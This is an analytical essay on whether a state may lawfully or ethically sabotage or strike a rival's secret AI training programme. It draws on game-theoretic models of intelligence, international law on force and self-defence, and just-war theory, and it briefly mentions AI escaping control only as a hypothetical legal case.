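*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) studies a similar contest over a nuclear weapon. One state secretly decides whether to build the weapon. If it doesn't, it can prove this by opening its facilities. If it keeps them closed, its enemy receives an intelligence report that is right with a known probability, and then decides whether to attack.

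The suspected state may prefer opening its facilities to being attacked, or it may find inspection so humiliating or dangerous that it would rather be attacked. Its enemy cannot tell which is true.

The paper's numerical example assumes that 90% of suspected states are the high-cost type, that they want the weapon very badly, and that intelligence is right 80% of the time. The 90% accuracy column in this table uses the same formulas.

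| | Intelligence right 80% of the time | Intelligence right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected state builds the weapon | 74% | 11% |
| Enemy attacks | 73% | 18% |
| Enemy attacks after a report of a weapon | 100% | 95% |
| Enemy attacks after a report of no weapon | 37.5% | 0% |
| Enemy attacks a state that has no weapon | 8% | 8% |
| A low-cost innocent state opens its facilities | Yes | No |

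With the poorer intelligence, the enemy can attack a state that has no weapon even after its spies correctly report that there is none. A high-cost state builds a weapon 82% of the time, and the spies miss a fifth of those weapons. Out of 100 high-cost states, about 16 would have a weapon that the spies missed, and about 14 would have no weapon and a correct report. After a report of no weapon, there is therefore still about a 53% chance that the state has one, which gives the enemy a reason to attack.

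Better intelligence makes the enemy more cautious because it discourages building. The change comes at an accuracy of about 86% (the article prints 82%, but its formula gives the higher figure). Attacks become much rarer, but the overall chance of a mistaken one barely changes, because far more of the suspected states are now innocent. For an individual innocent state that stays closed, however, the chance of being attacked falls from 50% to under 10%.

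Jelnov and colleagues conclude that a suspected state benefits when its enemy has better intelligence, so it can gain by leaking information to that enemy. B could do this without the humiliation of a formal inspection, but A would have to decide whether a leak was genuine.

The attacker in the model is in an easier position than A would be. Its attack always destroys the weapon, and both sides know how accurate the intelligence is. A doesn't know how reliable its source is or whether B's AI model would survive an attack.

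### Ambiguity before AGI

The longer A and B remain unsure about each other, the more chances they have to make a mistake. If an innocent B has a 1% chance in each quarter of showing enough indicators to trigger an attack, the chance is about 4% over one year and about 18% over five years.

Sarah Kreps makes a similar argument in her chapter in Kreps and colleagues. She calls the uncertain period before AGI the "pre-AGI zone" and compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that reaching AGI quickly and fairly openly could be safer than a long period of secrecy, and that AGI might even help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

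Speed alone would not help A. Kreps assumes governments can follow their rivals' progress through published test results, computing use and information about models, but B is hiding all of these. She also recognises that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that racing leads developers to neglect safety and security. A faster race might shorten the period of ambiguity but leave A less time to check each warning, so the case for openness is stronger than for speed.

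### Why an innocent state might stay silent

B might keep a harmless site closed for reasons other than protecting secrets. Its leaders may fear looking weak at home, or expect that one concession will lead to more demands. They may also doubt that A will attack. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that several of these reasons applied to Saddam Hussein, who wanted Iran to think he might have banned weapons and did not expect an invasion to overthrow him.

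A state that is behind in AI could bluff in the same way, by letting rivals think its models are better than they are. The resulting doubt may deter a rival that thinks the state already has a model that could do serious damage in retaliation. But if the rival thinks the state is still a few months from finishing such a model, the same doubt gives it a reason to attack now.

*Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) considers the possibility that a state without a bomb refuses inspection in order to provoke an attack and win support at home and abroad.

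Refusal is therefore evidence of a programme, but often weak evidence. Suppose that guilty states always refuse and innocent ones refuse half the time. If A already thinks there is a 77% chance that B has a programme, a refusal raises it to about 87%.

### What B should show when challenged

A cannot reasonably expect B to prove that it has no secret AI programme anywhere, but B can answer questions about a particular site. It could say who owns the building, account for the missing chips, and allow a third party accepted by both sides to check what the chips are doing. If B says the model is harmless, it could let outsiders test the model without giving them the weights. A does not need B's algorithms or a list of its other military sites.

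With a threshold of 40%, B's answer only has to bring A's estimate from 77% to below 40%. Passing a check that 90% of innocent states would pass, and that 15% of guilty ones could pass by cheating, would reduce it to about 36%. Patell and Guest add that if a rival expects a dangerous advantage to be temporary, reassurance only has to last until the situation changes.

A has obligations too. It should tell B, at least privately, what it suspects, because B cannot explain evidence it has never heard about. It should also tell B in advance what answer it would accept, or it may find a new reason for suspicion in whatever B says. Finally, A should ask only for what it would provide itself. If Beijing asked about an unexplained American data centre, Washington would have to offer the same access, including to privately owned sites.

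## What international law allows without Security Council approval

If B refuses to explain its site, A's government may ask its lawyers whether it can act anyway, but they will find little that deals with AI directly. The closest analysis is by Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, who wrote for the Lieber Institute on whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data China uses to develop AI. They concluded that China's AI development was extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not use force against it in self-defence. Lawyers have to answer most other questions by analogy with the law on cyberattacks and with disputes over nuclear programmes, especially Iran's.

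### Which acts count as force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state. A missile strike on B's data centre is plainly force, even if it kills nobody. If B rents its chips in a third country, a strike there would also be force against that country. But force on a state's territory does not break the rule if that state consents, so A would do much better to persuade the host government to shut the site down.

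The usual reference for cyberattacks is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), written by independent legal experts whom the CCDCOE, a NATO-linked research centre in Estonia, brought together. According to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, the manual counts a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of an ordinary use of force. The manual is not binding, but many governments have adopted the same test. A cyberattack that destroyed thousands of B's chips would very probably meet it. The United States would have trouble denying this, because it has said that a cyberattack counts as force if it does the kind of damage a bomb or missile would do. Some lawyers add that very minor damage does not count, so wrecking a single server might not qualify.

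An operation that ruins B's training run but leaves its machines intact is much harder to classify. Governments have taken different positions on cyber operations that cause no physical damage. The AI applications in the last column are inferred from those positions.

| State | Position on operations without physical damage | Would a spoiled training run be force? |
|---|---|---|
| Israel (2020) | Counts expected physical damage, injury or death, and leaves other cases for later study | Probably not |
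| Italy (2021) | Calls the matter controversial, but sees an argument if essential services stop | Probably not, if the public loses no services |
| Netherlands (2019) | Cannot rule out that a very serious financial or economic impact would count | Possibly, if B's losses were enormous |
| Norway (2021) | May count sabotage that causes widespread economic effects and destabilisation | Possibly, if the wider economy suffered |
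| France (2019) | May count the penetration of military systems to weaken French defences | Possibly, if the model belonged to B's armed forces |

Norway also lists other factors, including how severe and immediate the consequences are, how invasive the operation is, whether it has a military character and how far a state is involved. A's operation would be highly invasive and entirely the work of a state, which points towards a use of force. But it would injure nobody, and B might not notice the effects for months. According to CCDCOE, as of 2022 no state had called a non-destructive cyber operation against it a use of force. Corn and Jensen also think poisoning training data would probably not count as force. Based on present practice, spoiling a training run is most likely not a use of force.

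A would weaken this argument by stressing how important B's model is. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* describes criteria proposed by Michael Schmitt, a co-author of the Tallinn Manual, under which an operation is more likely to count as force the more it affects critical national interests. If A told its own parliament that the model would decide which state dominates the world, it would have difficulty telling B that ruining the model was a minor interference.

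The ban on threats of force matters for MAIM. Japan describes such a threat as one state indicating that it will use force unless another accepts its demands. A public warning that A will bomb any secret training run closely fits this description. B's hidden programme fits it poorly, since B has demanded nothing and does not want A to know about the programme. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. States tolerate some deterrent threats, including nuclear ones, and the legal scholar Asaf Lubin notes in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that the rules on threats remain underdeveloped. A could avoid the ban by threatening only sabotage that falls short of force.

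### Sabotage short of force

An operation that falls short of force can still be unlawful. States may not use coercion to intervene in matters that international law leaves to another state, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Corn and Jensen think coercion depends on the intended outcome, so an operation may be coercive if the saboteur means to dictate the other state's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. They still conclude that a carefully designed operation against training data might not break any rule, though they stress that they are not recommending one.

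Their conclusion probably fits a minor nuisance better than it fits A's plan, because the whole purpose of A's operation is to deny B the choice of having a particular model. B could also complain that A had violated its sovereignty by tampering with computers on its territory, though governments disagree about how strong that complaint would be. Lubin quotes the US Defense Department's top lawyer, who said in 2020 that no rule appeared to make every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace unlawful.

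In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Lieber Institute, August 2026), William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force legal officer, writes that a state does not use force merely by taking non-forceful steps to restrict another state's ability to use AI-enabled force against it. This helps A a little, but Boothby calls his remarks preliminary and mostly discusses how to deflect missiles. He does not consider whether ruining a training run would itself be forceful.

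A rival could use any legal opinion that approved a state's sabotage to justify sabotage of its own. If American lawyers concluded that corrupting a Chinese training run broke no rule, the United States would have no legal grounds to object when Chinese hackers did the same to OpenAI.

### Armed attack, necessity and proportionality

If A's act is a use of force, its only possible legal justification without B's consent or the Council's approval is self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought over US support for armed rebels, the ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. A state can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force without gaining a right to respond with force. CCDCOE's *Self-defence* calls the United States an outlier because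 it claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force.

Defensive force must also be necessary, meaning no peaceful alternative would work, and proportionate, meaning it goes no further than stopping the attack requires. The Dutch government calls the burden of proof heavy and says a state needs convincing proof of who is responsible. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the burden falls on the state using force, which must justify itself to the Security Council. A's single unchecked source would be a poor basis for that justification, particularly if A had never asked B to explain the site.

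This duty to report is a problem for a state that wants to act secretly. Brazil's published position quotes the ICJ's remark that a failure to report may indicate whether a state was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence. If A secretly destroyed B's chips and didn't report it, A would weaken its legal defence.

A strike could also give B a right to use force that it does not have today. A missile attack that destroyed a large data centre would very probably be an armed attack, and B could then lawfully use necessary and proportionate force to stop A from continuing. B would not have to use the same kind of weapon. Germany, Poland and Estonia, for example, all say that a state may answer a cyberattack with conventional weapons if it is serious enough to be an armed attack.

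### How close an attack must be

Article 51 doesn't mention attacks that have yet to happen. The traditional rule for responding to them comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The Statesman describes this as the standard that still prevails for self-defence before an attack. A has had time to deliberate and still has a choice of means, so it fails Webster's test if his words are taken literally.

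The ICJ has never decided whether a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. It left the question open in the *Nicaragua* case because neither side had raised it. It came closer in *Armed Activities*, a 2005 ruling on Uganda's military intervention in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Court observed that the security needs in a key Ugandan document were essentially preventive. It held that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits, and that other means are available, including an appeal to the Security Council. A's fear of falling behind B is a perceived security interest in this sense.

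Lawyers and governments read Article 51 in three main ways. The restrictive reading allows self-defence only after an armed attack has begun. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, says pre-emptive strikes are always illegal without the Council's authorisation. Switzerland also requires an armed attack to occur first.

Under a more common reading, a state may defend itself against an imminent attack. France accepts this only for a cyberattack that is about to begin "in an imminent and certain manner" and would be serious enough. It expressly rejects preventive self-defence. Brazil also accepts self-defence against an imminent attack, but says that neither Article 51 nor customary law gives states a right to prevent a more distant one.

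### Looser tests of imminence

In *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense* (2012), Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more flexible set of factors for judging whether an attack is imminent. He was writing about attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups, and drew on largely private discussions within and between governments. Britain and Australia later endorsed his factors, though critics objected that the principles mainly reflect the views of powerful states. Applying them to a rival state's AI programme extends them beyond their original purpose.

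| Bethlehem's factor | What A knows about B |
|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy of the threat | The model is probably unfinished, and A has no date for any attack |
| Probability of an attack | Unknown, and B has threatened no one |
| Whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity | A knows of no earlier armed attacks by B |
| Likely scale of the harm if A does nothing | Possibly very large |
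| Whether A will have other chances to defend itself with less harm to others | Possibly few, if B finishes and copies its model |

Bethlehem would not require A to know exactly where or how an attack would come, but would still require a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that one was imminent. The possible scale of the harm and the shrinking opportunity to act both favour A's case, but neither is evidence that B has decided to attack.

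The gap in A's case is clearer under Australia's test. George Brandis, then its attorney-general, said in 2017 that a state may act when its enemy is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state will otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively. He was thinking of fast threats, and asked whether a state had to wait if a cyberattack could cause mass deaths in a split second. Under the fait accompli argument, A must also act now or lose the chance, but that satisfies at most the part of the test about the last opportunity. B may be committed to building a model, but A has no evidence that B is committed to attacking anyone with it.

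On the widest reading of the imminence requirement, a sufficiently terrible threat does not have to be close. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 said the idea of an imminent threat had to adapt to the capabilities and aims of modern adversaries, and argued for acting even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Some scholars would relax the requirement for AI in particular, letting a state act against a latent threat of grave force from AI-controlled machines, but they admit this is controversial.

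Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, rejects the wide reading in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). He argues that it would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war, and that only a handful of states and experts support it. The wide reading would also apply to every state, so China could cite an uncertain but terrible threat from a secret American model. Because China has fewer chips, its claim to be losing its last chance to act would be more plausible than Washington's.

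### Training, secret deployment and actual attacks

The three readings give different answers about a forcible strike at different stages of B's programme.

| Reading of Article 51 | B is training the model | B is running it in secret | B is using it in armed attacks on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack must have begun | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful if necessary and proportionate |
| An imminent attack is enough | Unlawful | Unlawful, unless B is about to attack | Lawful if necessary and proportionate |
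| A grave future threat is enough | Arguably lawful | Arguably lawful | Lawful if necessary and proportionate |

Secret deployment by itself changes little about what the law allows, because designing weapons or doing research with a model is not an attack. In the earlier example, where A learns that B will use its model that night to shut down A's power grid, most lawyers would probably say A may act first if the shutdown would kill many people.

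Even hostile use of the model may not be an armed attack. Stealing A's secrets, for example, would be espionage. Crashing aircraft by disabling air traffic control, Denmark's example, could be an armed attack. France says that several smaller cyberattacks could together be grave enough to count as one, especially if the same attacker coordinates them. A would also have to show that destroying the data centre would help end the attacks. If B could switch to copies of the model elsewhere within minutes, a strike on one building might achieve too little to be necessary.

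If a private company in B attacked A without the knowledge of B's government, some states would deny that A could use force in self-defence. France and Brazil generally require a state to be behind an armed attack, while Germany and Poland accept that non-state groups can commit one. The published positions on cyberattacks offer little help with the even harder case of an AI that had escaped everyone's control.

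### The High-level Panel's answer

In 2004, after the invasion of Iraq, a panel of sixteen senior figures reported to the UN Secretary-General on threats to peace. Its members included Brent Scowcroft, a former American national security adviser, and Qian Qichen, a former Chinese foreign minister. The panel accepted that a state may use proportionate force against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it. It then considered threats that a state claims are real but not imminent, such as a hostile government acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons.

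The panel said that a state with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should take them to the Security Council. If the Council refused, the state would by definition still have time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and could return to the military option later. The panel thought that letting states decide for themselves was too great a risk to world order, because allowing one state to act this way would mean allowing every state to do so.

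The claim that A would still have time is weaker for AI than for the other threats the panel considered. B's attack could be years away while A has only weeks to stop the model, so the lack of an imminent attack does not guarantee that A could still stop it by force later. If B could veto the resolution, the Council's refusal would also be a poor measure of A's evidence.

The panel's other reason, which does not depend on time, is that if state A may strike state B on its own judgement, B may strike A on the same terms, and each has to plan for that. Scowcroft and Qian, who came from the two countries now leading in AI, both endorsed this conclusion a decade before the present race began.

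### Whether building powerful AI is unlawful

A would have difficulty showing that B has already broken the law by building its model in secret. In its Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ said that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself, except rules that the state has accepted by treaty or otherwise. B has accepted no such limits on AI, whereas Iran accepted limits on nuclear weapons when it joined the NPT. Without a treaty, B also has no general duty to tell A about its computing.

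Writing specifically about AI supports the same conclusion. Lubin reviews the Charter, the laws of war and international criminal law, and finds that all three do little to regulate peacetime preparations for war, including the development of military AI. He considers this a serious failing and wants the law to change. The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) says that general principles such as sovereignty, non-intervention and due diligence apply when states develop and use military AI. These principles could make a particular activity unlawful, but none of them forbids training a powerful model. If B smuggled in chips, it may have broken the exporting country's laws, but that does not make the training run a violation of international law.

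A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful act. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must normally first ask the other to stop and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end once the other state complies.

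If B's training is lawful, A has no right to take countermeasures against it. Corn and Jensen reach this conclusion about most AI research and development. If B used the model to interfere unlawfully in A's elections, for example, A could respond with a cyber operation that would otherwise be unlawful, provided the operation stayed short of force. But under the Commission's commentary, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so A's sincere belief would not excuse it if it blamed the wrong state.

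A can still respond in unfriendly but lawful ways. It can end scientific cooperation, refuse visas or stop selling chips to B, as long as no treaty forbids this. Lawyers call these acts retorsion, and A can use them even if B has not broken international law.

A treaty on AI could make B's programme unlawful if B joined it. *Article XII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, published by campaigners against superintelligence, would go much further by authorising members to sabotage or destroy AI hardware if they had credible evidence of a forbidden project, even in a country that had not joined. Outside emergencies, members would first have to try other steps, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. They would have to explain each action publicly, and a council of members would review it afterwards.

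The draft treaty adopts a broad reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter, under which self-defence may require pre-emptive action to prevent superintelligence. Members could agree among themselves not to treat such a strike as aggression, but the Charter would still protect non-members.

### The plea of necessity

A state can sometimes excuse a breach of international law by pleading necessity, even if the other state has done nothing wrong. The International Law Commission's classic example is Britain's 1967 bombing of the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, to limit an oil spill. Under Article 25 of the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the act must be the only way for the state to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community as a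 whole. The plea also fails if the state helped to create the situation, or if the rule it broke excludes necessity as an excuse.

In a 1997 case about a dam project on the Danube, the ICJ said that a distant peril could be "imminent" if it was certain and inevitable. This resembles Vergara's view that certainty matters more than nearness in time. A peril from B's model could therefore be imminent years in advance, but A would have to prove that it was certain, and A can only estimate its probability.

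The other conditions are also hard for A to meet. Attack is not A's only way to protect itself if stronger networks or talks with B might work. B would say that its most advanced technology is an essential interest. A may also have helped to create the danger by racing to build similar models.

The plea would be more convincing if B had refused every warning and A then used sabotage short of force against a system certain to escape human control. A would be protecting an interest that B and everyone else shared. Nobody has tested this argument in court, and it would need far better evidence than A has.

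Necessity almost certainly cannot excuse a missile strike. Under Article 26, no excuse in the articles covers a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot set it aside. Most lawyers put the ban on force, or at least on aggression, in this category. A minority argues that smaller uses of force fall outside it. When Yugoslavia sued Belgium in 1999 over NATO's bombing, Belgium pleaded necessity, but the ICJ never ruled on the plea.

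Gill accepts that other states sometimes tolerate force that has no clear legal basis. His possible examples are the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, the Kosovo campaign and Israel's 2007 strike on the Syrian reactor. In each case, he says, a negotiated settlement was almost impossible and the attacker used no more force than the emergency required. If A struck before asking B about its site, it could not claim that a negotiated settlement was almost impossible.

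### How lawyers judged the attacks on Iran

The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are the most recent test of preventive force against a weapons programme, and most of the lawyers who commented thought them illegal. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) called the June 2025 strikes manifest violations of the UN Charter because Iran had launched no attack and none was imminent. According to Just Security, Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, argued within hours that Israel's operation was almost certainly illegal. Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, found that Israel failed even a generous test, which allows force in the last window to stop an attack, because there was no public evidence that this window had arrived.

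Lawyers were at least as critical of the attack in February 2026. Asia Pacific Report (2026) notes that Israel itself called the strikes "preventive", a justification with no basis in international law. Milanovic told Middle East Eye that they were "clearly illegal". More than 100 experts wrote in a letter that there was no evidence of an imminent Iranian threat (reproduced in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*, 2026).

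Some lawyers defended the 2025 strikes by arguing that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, so Israel was not starting a new one. O'Connell replied that an armed conflict requires organised fighting between the two sides, and there was none when Israel attacked. Others object to reading the Charter so strictly. Sharon (2026), in *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar*, reports that some experts consider a dogmatic approach to international law a failure in the face of tyranny. They are mainly arguing that the strikes were morally right, which doesn't answer the legal objection.

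A would have a weaker legal case for striking B than Israel had for striking Iran. Iran had a long record of hostility to Israel, and the IAEA had found it in breach of its obligations. B has threatened no one and has signed no agreement on AI. A also could not claim to be continuing an existing conflict. If the strikes on Iran were unlawful, it is hard to see how a strike on B could be lawful.

### Whether the rules are changing

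The mild response of several Western governments has led some lawyers to ask whether the law is changing. Customary international law can change if states widely adopt a new practice and accept it as law. Völkerrechtsblog warned in 2025 that supportive statements from the United States, Australia, Germany and France could make preventive force seem more and more normal. In March 2026 the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen suggested that the reaction to the new war might signal the return of an old right of "self-preservation" for states that believe their existence is at stake, though they had reservations about such a right.

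Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) rejects this interpretation. A state that wants to change a customary rule has to propose a new rule that every state could use, and neither the United States nor Israel did so. They also did not seek the Security Council's approval, and would not have won nine votes even without a veto. According to the article, even the governments that supported the attack probably would not accept a right of self-preservation if others used it against them.

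Gill had already made the related point, about the earlier strikes, that silence or an expression of "understanding" does not show that a government accepts a new rule, and that changing a peremptory norm would take the agreement of nearly all states. This is the better view of current law. But powerful states and their friends have suffered little for breaking it, and A may conclude that it would suffer little too. That is a prediction about how other governments would react, and A's lawyers should not present it to ministers as a legal justification.

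### Whether a data centre is a lawful target

Once A and B are fighting, a separate body of law governs what each may attack. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so whether a target is lawful does not depend on whether the use of force was legal. There is little precedent for attacks on commercial data centres. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the March drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites as the first documented deliberate attack on such centres in a military operation.

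A building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to AI. A data centre that trains, updates or runs military AI systems can qualify. One that only trained a military model in the past does not, because the site must have a current or planned military use. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian. An attacker also cannot bomb a site to find out what it does.

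This is a serious obstacle for A, which does not know what B's model is for. A purely commercial or scientific model would not make the building a military target, even if B's army might use it one day.

Many sites are used for both military and civilian work. Under the American and Israeli view, military use makes the whole building a target, and A would not have to count the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must weigh the harm to the civilian parts and take feasible precautions to reduce it. Under either view, A would have to consider harm to people in the building and damage to civilian property nearby.

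Governments can make military and civilian data centres easier to tell apart by keeping military computing separate. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft reserves two of its American cloud regions exclusively for the Defense Department. This separation would give an enemy at war with the United States a strong case for treating those sites as military targets, and less excuse for hitting Microsoft's ordinary data centres.

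## The ethics of attacking a capability before it is used

An act that the law forbids may still be morally right, because the legal requirement of an imminent attack rests partly on conditions that do not hold between states. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), discusses women who killed violent husbands in their sleep because they believed the men would soon kill them. Courts have denied these women a plea of self-defence, even when the courts accepted that the belief was reasonable. The law can be this strict partly because police and courts are supposed to protect people from future attacks. A threatened state has no police to call, and its rival may be able to veto any help from the Security Council.

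### Walzer's "sufficient threat"

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a state may strike first, and earlier than the *Caroline* standard allows, but he rejects purely preventive attacks. He sees a great moral difference between killing soldiers who are carrying out an aggressive plan and killing soldiers who have done nothing wrong and may or may not become a danger one day.

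Walzer requires a "sufficient threat", which has three parts: a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly increases the risk.

Walzer's main example is the Six Day War. In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay mobilized for long. Israel attacked on June 5. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war, but he still calls the Israeli strike a clear case of legitimate anticipation.

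B's covert training run does not meet the condition of manifest intent, because B has threatened nobody. Even boasts by B's leaders about dominating the world with AI would not be enough, because Walzer says that ranting is not in itself a threat.

B is certainly preparing something, but A does not know that it is an attack. A powerful model has many more peaceful uses than an army massed on a border. Walzer also excludes the ordinary preparations of an arms race unless they break a limit that the rivals have agreed on, formally or tacitly, and A and B have no such limit. A would have a better argument for attacking if both had observed a tacit limit on the size of their training runs for years and B had secretly gone far above it.

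A's case is strongest on the danger of waiting, because A may be unable to stop B once B has copied the model. But this condition also requires that A have no way to protect itself except by fighting, and A has other ways. A also does not know its deadline, whereas Israel knew roughly how long it could keep its reservists mobilised.

A supporter of attack could object that B's intent might become clear only when A can no longer resist. This is a serious problem for a theory that Walzer developed with armies in mind. But if intent were not required, A could attack a state merely for growing stronger, which is the kind of war Walzer wants to rule out. It would be more reasonable to let A rely on secret evidence of intent, such as a stolen war plan, as well as on public threats, but A has neither kind of evidence.

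Walzer's conditions apply to starting a war, so they do not settle whether A may secretly sabotage a training run. He prefers measures short of war whenever they would work nearly as well. He also warns against concluding too quickly from a limited hostile act that the state behind it wants war, and B should remember this if it discovers sabotage.

### Luban's objections and his exception

The legal philosopher David Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, judges a moral rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He concludes that a rule letting a state attack whenever fighting now looks better than fighting later would cause far too many wars. During the Cold War, for example, that rule would have justified a first strike by either superpower that saw a military opportunity.

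The rule would also apply where people's judgement is least reliable. Reasonable officials disagree about distant threats, and people seldom think rationally when the stakes are very high. Even the leaders of a threatening state may not know what they will want in a few years.

A rule permitting preventive attacks would create threats. If A may attack B because of a guess about the future, B has good reason to fear A, and the same rule then allows B to attack. A public policy of striking secret AI projects would have the same effect, because it would confirm to B an intention that B may now only suspect. Dishonest governments could also exploit the rule, but Luban puts less weight on this because his other objections hold even if every government is sincere.

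Luban leaves a narrow exception for attacks on what he calls rogue states. These are militaristic states with an ideology that approves of violence, a history of acting on it, and a growing ability to threaten others. His model is Germany in the mid-1930s, when Hitler had already made his aims public and begun to rearm. B fits this description only in its growing ability to threaten others.

Luban judges whether a rogue state's attack is imminent by its probability instead of its timing, so an attack might count as imminent if it were, say, 80% likely. He anticipates that this standard could be abused by adding up small risks over many years. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year, the chance of at least one attack is about 80% over 15 years. Luban would not call that attack imminent, because an enemy that is only 10% likely to attack in a given year probably does not intend to. The estimate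 has to rest on the enemy's record, policies and likely intentions, not on the possibility that something will eventually go wrong.

Only the likely victim may use the exception, and only against a threat of armed attack on its people's basic rights. If threats to prosperity counted, Luban argues, Japan could have justified Pearl Harbor, because the American navy could cut off imports that Japan's economy needed. State A therefore could not strike state B merely because B's model would ruin A's technology companies or make B much richer than A.

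Shue (2005) reads Luban as largely defending the Bush administration's policy. Luban does make an exception that sometimes lets a state attack a rogue state long before the threat is close. But he thinks Iraqi weapons would have threatened Iran or perhaps Israel, so the United States and Britain had no right to invade because of them. A bigger weakness of his exception is that each government would decide for itself which of its rivals were rogue states.

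### Who is liable to attack

McMahan focuses more on what the people A might kill have done. In his terms, a person is liable to attack if he has forfeited his right not to be attacked through his own actions. A necessary and proportionate attack then does not wrong him. McMahan thinks people become liable by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, whereas the traditional view bases liability on posing a threat.

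He imagines a five-year-old whose genes make him more than 99% likely to become a serial killer, whatever treatment he gets. It might be permissible to confine the child for life, but this would wrong him, and society would owe him as normal and happy a life as possible. Killing him would be disproportionate. The child has done nothing, however reliable the prediction is. McMahan (2007) rejects preventive punishment for the same reason.

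In another of McMahan's cases, you are about to be temporarily paralysed, and an old enemy has written a detailed plan to kill you while you are helpless. The police do not believe you, and you have nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks you may kill your enemy, even though no attack is imminent, because he has made himself liable by planning one. He argues that people can also become liable through an earlier offence that makes a later attack more likely, or simply by forming the intention to kill, although others can rarely be sure of an intention.

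The officials who run B's programme could be liable in this way if they were planning aggression, but they would probably not be in the data centre when A struck it. McMahan's reasoning about soldiers also applies to the people who would be there.

| Person | Liability if B is planning aggression |
|---|---|
| Official who made the plan | Liable, but probably somewhere else |
| Engineer who knows the plan and works towards it | Liable |
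| Engineer who thinks the model is for medical research | Little or none |
| Guard who volunteered for the army | Possibly liable |
| Guard whom the army conscripted | Very little |
| Cleaner, or a resident nearby | None |

If B is not planning aggression or another injustice, nobody in the table is liable. The volunteer is a difficult case. McMahan sees some merit in the argument that a soldier who enlists commits himself in advance to obeying unjust orders, and so shares responsibility once his government starts planning an unjust war. He rejects the broader claim that mere readiness to obey makes someone liable, because most people would obey an authority that told them to do harm.

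A could still try to justify killing people who are not liable by arguing that the attack would prevent a greater evil. McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, calls this a necessity justification, a moral argument separate from the legal plea of necessity. The attack must save more people than it kills if the deaths are a side effect, and substantially more if the attacker intends them. If A bombed the chips and killed staff who were nearby, their deaths would be a side effect. If A timed the strike to kill the engineers who could rebuild the programme, it would intend their deaths, as Israel did when it killed Iranian nuclear scientists. McMahan concludes that only a nearly apocalyptic danger could justify a preventive war on these grounds, because the deaths the war causes are almost certain and the harm it prevents is speculative.

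His best historical candidate for a justified preventive attack is Osirak. He argues that Israel reasonably believed it would lose its only realistic chance to attack once the reactor was running, because bombing it then would release radioactive material. He stresses that Israel attacked on a Sunday, when the French engineers were away, and caused no casualties. But the raid did kill people, and at least the French civilian among them was presumably not liable, so Israel would need to justify that death on grounds of necessity. Reiter's evidence that Iraq could not have made a bomb there unnoticed makes that harder to do.

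### Hostile use and loss of control

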